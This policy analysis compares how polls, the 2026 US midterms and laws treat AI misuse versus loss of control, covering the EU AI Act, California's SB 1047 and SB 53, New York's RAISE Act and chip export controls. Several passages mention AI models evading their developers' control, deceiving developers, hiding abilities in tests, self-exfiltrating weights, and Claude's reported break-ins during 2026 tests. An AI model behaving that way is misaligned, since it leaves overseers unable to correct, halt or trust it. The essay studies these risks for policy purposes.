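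But people who rank an issue low may still sincerely worry about it. In YouGov's April 2023 retest, 66% of Americans were concerned that nuclear weapons could end humanity, yet disarmament was not the focus of that year's elections. People can take a danger seriously and still think that it is far off or that their vote can't affect it, or they may have more urgent concerns, such as paying rent.

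The phrase "don't care" in The Argument's headline is too strong, because its survey let voters choose only two top issues. A voter who ranked AI third, just behind prices and health care, counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Polls that ask about AI alone make voters seem to care a lot. In a Fox News poll published the day before The Argument began its survey, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). They did not have to say which other issues the government should put off to do so.

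Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see the effects in their own lives. Their survey offers some evidence for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make people care about the issue.

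Jain compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. A quiet opinion can quickly start to matter. The comparison fits loss of control less well, because the court's decision gave voters an obvious party to blame, whereas an escaped AI system might come from a company that both parties had courted.

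The Argument's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that hypothetical questions can also exaggerate how far voters would go. In the survey, voters said they would support measures such as a universal basic income if AI caused the problems they feared, but people may picture payments of $15,000 or $50,000 a year. Asking voters whether they would support strict AI laws after a disaster can exaggerate support in the same way.

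### Nobody trusts the people in charge

Distrust of companies makes people want AI rules, but distrust of government makes them doubt that the rules will work.

Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little and 3% had a lot. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of Americans trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

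Americans don't trust the government much more. In a May poll, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds thought that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in polls since 2023. The doubt therefore predates Trump's return to office, although 67% of AP-NORC's respondents disapproved of his handling of AI.

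Yet most people want this government to do more. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans in February and March 2026, and 68% in June and July, thought it had done too little to regulate AI. The three-point rise could easily be due to chance. In each survey, 8% thought it had done too much. People can want regulation from a government they don't expect to deliver it, but those who expect nothing from a law are unlikely to campaign for it. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may have helped raise support to 86%, because it let respondents imagine standards set by neither companies nor politicians.

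Americans also have no settled view on which level of government should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites polling in which voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. The group supports state regulation, so it had a reason to choose that polling. But both results can be accurate, since someone may believe that AI needs national rules and still trust their state government more than the federal one.

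Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. About four in ten of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Balara reported that when Fox News made voters pick a party in April, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, but that question didn't measure how many would have preferred to say neither.

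The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, saw an opportunity for whichever party could persuade the public that it had the right approach to AI. The midterms were the first national election in which both parties had much reason to make that case.

### What the midterms were about

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The first two are structural harms, while the third can involve misuse, malfunction or too much time online. None of these issues is mainly about loss of control.

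Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) described opposition to data centres as one of the most discussed topics of the campaign, along with Trump, the cost of living and corruption. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements that called the Republican senator, Darlene Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs. Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry's side, and she lost.

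Several commentators wrote that voters' anger over data centres had helped the Democrats in the 2026 midterms, including Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* and Talking Points Memo (2026) in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second district.

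Polls after the election seem to disagree about how much AI mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was the lowest-ranked option, with 1% of voters saying it had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

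Both figures can be right, because a voter can have half a dozen major factors, whereas Cygnal asked what drove the vote, from a list that also included prices and Trump. The same difference separates the 77% who told Fox that AI regulation was urgent from the 6% who put AI in their top two issues for The Argument. In Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were "a top issue", which is easy to misread as *the* top issue. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would count towards the 56% even if she had no opinion about AI.

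When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Buchanan's two results together look much like the summer polls, in which people widely supported AI rules but gave the issue low priority.

### Winners, losers and money

Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "boosters". This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans in competitive districts favoured AI, most of the losers would too, even if the issue hadn't changed any votes.

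The campaign spending has the same problem. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, put $250 million from the crypto and AI industries into the races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money in competitive contests backed losers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that the pro-regulation group Public First (no relation to the London polling firm) called this a crushing blow to the industry. But Republicans lost so widely that year that money backing them in close races was likely to go to losers, whatever the donors wanted.

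Two groups hostile to the AI industry opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. By Gage's count, groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, while the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. These defeats could reflect money, the careful choice of weak candidates to oppose or the national swing, as well as public worry about AI.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, was more cautious. It judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the results had made strong AI legislation much more likely. This view fits the evidence best. Politicians can become more careful about AI without proof that it cost a colleague her seat.

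### Did fear of losing control move votes?

The ballot measures are the only case in which voters clearly acted on an AI issue. Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Because the ballot question was only about data centres, these voters did not have to trust a party or rank AI above prices. They could see the site, name the drawbacks and stop the project themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

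Annenberg's surveys suggest that most of this opposition did not come from a fear of runaway AI. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, far more than chance would explain. Over the same months, the share expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. If growing fear of AI had driven the opposition, both figures should have risen.

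Heavy AI users' answers suggest the same. Only 29% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose data centres in their area (60% compared with 64%).

Annenberg finished its survey before AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real systems, so fear of losing control could have grown by November. Even so, few people voted mainly because of it. In Cygnal's poll, all AI issues together were the main reason for only 1% of votes, and loss of control can account for only part of that. Even a fraction of 1% can matter in a close race, but only if those voters would otherwise have chosen the other candidate.

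Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in a Newsweek webinar that voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". These voters feared losing control of their own lives rather than of an AI system. A few may have feared both, and voting down a data centre was one of the few direct ways they had to slow AI. An exit poll that asked data centre opponents for their reasons, with electricity bills, noise, jobs and runaway AI as separate answers, would show how many had both fears.

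## Laws and agreements made under each description of the risk

Governments have banned some misuses of AI. When they have acted on loss of control, they have mostly required companies to publish plans and report accidents. The public's greater fear of misuse may explain part of this difference, but lobbying and the difficulty of proving that AI could escape control probably explain more. For example, large majorities of Americans support a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, yet neither California nor New York requires one.

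### Matching remedies to risks

Fines and prison sentences can deter people from selling an app that undresses women in photographs. Because these penalties can't deter an AI system, remedies for loss of control have to target the system itself and the company that trains it. Some remedies involve a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

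| Remedy | Use against misuse | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on products or acts | Deter sellers and users | Very little |
| Limits on access to models or chips | Keep them from hostile users | Slow down only the developers they affect |
| Security for model weights | Keeps thieves out | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Testing before release | Shows whether a model helps with weapons or hacking | Shows whether it evades oversight, unless it behaves differently in tests |
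| Incident reporting | Reveals new kinds of crime | Gives early warning of escapes |
| Power to halt a system | Stops a criminal's agent that runs on the developer's computers | Stops a runaway system, if it can't avoid being shut down |
| Limits on training or capability | Reduce what criminals can do with AI | Keep companies from building systems they can't control |

Every remedy here except bans helps at least a little with both misuse and loss of control, so legislators who disagree about which is worse can often vote for the same bill. But a remedy that works in one case may fail in another. For example, if a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer's off switch can't shut down the stolen copy.

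### The European ban on "nudification" apps

In January 2026 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been producing sexualised images of people who had not consented. The European Commission said only that it was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). By May the Parliament and the member states had agreed on a ban, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

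The AI Act's new ban, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies not only to apps designed for the purpose but also to companies that sell AI systems without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Otherwise, the maker of Grok, a general chatbot, could have blamed the users.

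Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna" in EU law, which had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as a matter of privacy and transparency. In the Parliament's press release *AI Act*, he said the apps harmed "real people, overwhelmingly women". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch also supported a ban, but warned in its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) that careless wording could catch legitimate uses.

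The ban became law as part of a package that otherwise gave companies more time. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, before the January calls for a ban, and the package delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Legislators could therefore vote to please companies and protect victims at the same time.

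### Loss of control in the European code

The EU had already written loss of control into a less prominent document. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's binding duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that companies with the most advanced models must always consider:

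- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs the code has to work out how each risk could lead to harm, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The tests also have to allow for a model that hides its abilities. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, although it has to justify them and show them to the EU's AI Office.

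Some of the code's terms cover both misuse and loss of control. Its definition of "exfiltration" (getting a model's weights out of secure storage) applies whether an outsider or the model itself removes them.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters changed their minds several times about which risks to include, and early drafts also listed violations of fundamental rights. In the final text, non-consensual intimate images appear only among many examples of other risks that companies should consider. The experts gave loss of control more prominence than this form of abuse, which politicians banned a year later.

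Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and companies that decline to sign it lose some legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported.

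xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the passage on loss of control, and left out those on transparency and copyright. At least for xAI, then, loss of control was not the sticking point. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it is too early to tell how much the code has changed companies' behaviour.

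### California's two bills

California legislators have passed two bills about catastrophic harm from AI, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The table compares their texts in AGORA, a database of AI laws, which lists them as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53* (2025).

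| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the opening findings | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberweapons | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt |

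The findings of SB 1047 were mostly about misuse, but its strongest remedies, including a shutdown requirement, suited loss of control. SB 53 describes the risk more broadly. It names loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. But its remedies are weaker, and it has no shutdown requirement.

Wiener defended SB 1047 by pointing to misuse. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause harms such as shutting down the electric grid or building chemical weapons, and that this was "not science fiction at all". News reports gave more attention to loss of control. Michigan Public (2024) described the bill's shutdown requirement as a "kill switch" for systems that people misused or that "went rogue".

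Technology companies fought the bill, which would also have let the state attorney general hold developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), a Meta executive argued that the bill would endanger open-source models, which anyone can download and change, and that it relied on standards that did not exist. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener amended the bill to address some of the industry's criticism. Brookings (2024) found that possible misrepresentations of the text had influenced the final amendment.

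In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that he had recently signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Requiring such evidence favours rules on harms that have already happened, such as deepfakes, over rules on loss of control, which nobody has yet seen on a large scale.

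After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, and SB 53 followed its advice. AI safety groups, unions and Anthropic supported the new bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An earlier version had passed the state senate by 37 votes to none. The committee reports that legislators dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, all "to address opposition concerns".

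SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

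Claude's four break-ins during tests in 2026 would probably not have qualified because, as far as is known, they hurt nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the break-ins met that condition.

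### New York follows, with a shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's definition of catastrophic risk largely matches California's, including the phrase about evading control, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

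New York's final law is also weaker than the original bill. The bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law has lower fines and does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

President Trump's administration opposes state AI laws on principle. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reports that he ordered the Justice Department to challenge those that might interfere with trade between states or with free speech. Even so, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). John Bailey, who wrote the AEI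 paper, thinks this is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

In September 2026, Governor Hochul suggested that New York might need a stronger measure, a "kill switch" for AI, following California's lead. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, describes her suggestion as a response to inaction in Congress. The office that would oversee the state's existing law had just made its first full-time hire, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

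By November, New York planned to have its own research centre test AI models instead of simply trusting the companies (Shanklin, *New York will independently test AI models*, 2026). The attorney general had also created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Two months after the summer's incidents, the state was adding back some of the outside checking that legislators had removed.

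### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. When it introduced the main controls in October 2022, officials cited Chinese weapons programmes, military decision-making and surveillance. These concerns are mainly about misuse by a hostile state.

Politicians from both parties have supported the controls but disagreed about how strict they should be. The chipmaker Nvidia objects that the controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. Chinese companies got round the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November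 2026).

The controls can slow development considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls.

Among the measures in force here, this measure comes closest to limiting training, but it applies to Chinese companies. It does nothing directly to keep American systems under control. It might help indirectly if a larger lead over China made American developers willing to spend more time on safety, though they could also use the lead to develop AI faster.

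### Can companies agree to slow down?

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 raised an antitrust problem that a ban on nudification apps doesn't. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can decide on its own to delay a model, but if three developers agree to delay, their customers lose the benefit of competition, and a good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

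On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public isn't enough by itself.

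Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage companies from talking to one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit imposed by law would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

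On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Their proposal addresses loss of control more directly than most from the industry.

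Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower scores mean better predictions, so the agreement would set a score that no company's model could go below unless the company showed its safeguards.

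Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

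Kaplan objected to how the limits would be measured, but he did not reject limits as such. Compute (the amount of calculation used in training) is easier to check, and California and New York already use it to decide which models their laws cover. But compute also does not capture improvements in training methods, which let a company do more with the same number of chips. Any agreement would also need to include companies that had not made the proposal, some of them in China.

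### What explains the pattern?

The remedies that governments chose only partly match the risks they named.

| Measure | Main risk in the text | Main remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Misuse | Product ban, large fines | In force |
| EU code of practice | Misuse and loss of control | Testing, security, reporting | Voluntary, backed by binding duties |
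| SB 1047 | Mostly misuse | Shutdown, testing, audits | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Misuse and loss of control | Published plans, reporting | In force |
| RAISE Act | Misuse and loss of control | Published plans, reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Chip export controls | Misuse by a rival state | Access limits | In force, recently widened |

Laws and agreements used bans and access limits to address misuse, and testing and reporting to address loss of control. The power to halt a system and limits on a country's own AI training did not become law. How much a bill demanded of companies seems to have mattered more than which risk it named. SB 1047's author defended it by warning of power cuts and chemical weapons, so public fear of misuse should have helped the bill if public perceptions decided the outcome. Newsom vetoed it, then signed a bill that named loss of control.

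This is consistent with lobbying. The California committee's list is unusually direct evidence because it connects particular cuts to the opponents' concerns. But lobbying explains why the remedies were weak better than it explains which risks the laws addressed. The industry was also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic supported and business groups opposed. And xAI's influence did not prevent a European ban that followed a scandal about its chatbot.

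Competition with China explains the chip controls and much of Trump's resistance to a slowdown. It also played some part in California, where Newsom stressed the state's lead in AI, but it doesn't easily explain why he accepted safety plans and refused audits. If a few weeks' delay would have let China catch up, the plans and the testing behind them would have been a problem too, because they also take time.

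Party control explains what happened in Washington much better than what happened in California. Democrats controlled California's legislature in both years, and a Democratic governor vetoed their bill. Republicans held both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and the White House was hostile to state regulation. But even in Congress, the split was not purely partisan. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which mentions loss of control, according to Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, which will show how much party control had been holding back federal laws.

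The best explanation for the strength and speed of the nudification ban is that the harm is easy to prove. A victim can show the image to a court, and a regulator can test whether an app produces more of them. Nobody can offer such proof that an AI system will escape human control. Apollo Research also argues that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", so it is hard to define an offence based on it. AI-assisted biological weapons are also misuse, but their danger is nearly as hard to demonstrate in advance as that of a runaway system, and SB 1047 failed even though it covered them.

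If proof matters this much, the incidents of summer 2026 should have made it easier to pass laws on loss of control. Hochul's remarks about a kill switch and New York's plans for testing are early signs that they did, although testing falls far short of a power to halt a system. Six measures are far too few to separate these explanations properly, especially since one event can support several of them, as the Grok scandal did by both alarming the public and providing proof.

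### Where the laws and the public part ways

Legislators wrote loss of control into SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code despite little public pressure to do so. Most Americans put misuse first when they have to choose between the two risks, and few rank AI among their most important issues. SB 53 even requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. That requirement is more likely to have come from expert reports and campaign groups than from voters.

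Large majorities supported outside checks and off switches in 2026 polls, but California dropped its audit requirement and neither state required an off switch. This is partly because the public gives AI low priority. A legislator who removes an audit requirement will hear from the companies within a week, but probably never from the voters who supported it in a poll.

Voters may also not learn about the incidents that would make them care. Both states exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws, partly with good reason, because a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but the public will still depend on the company itself, a whistleblower or a journalist to learn whether a particular company lost control of its model.
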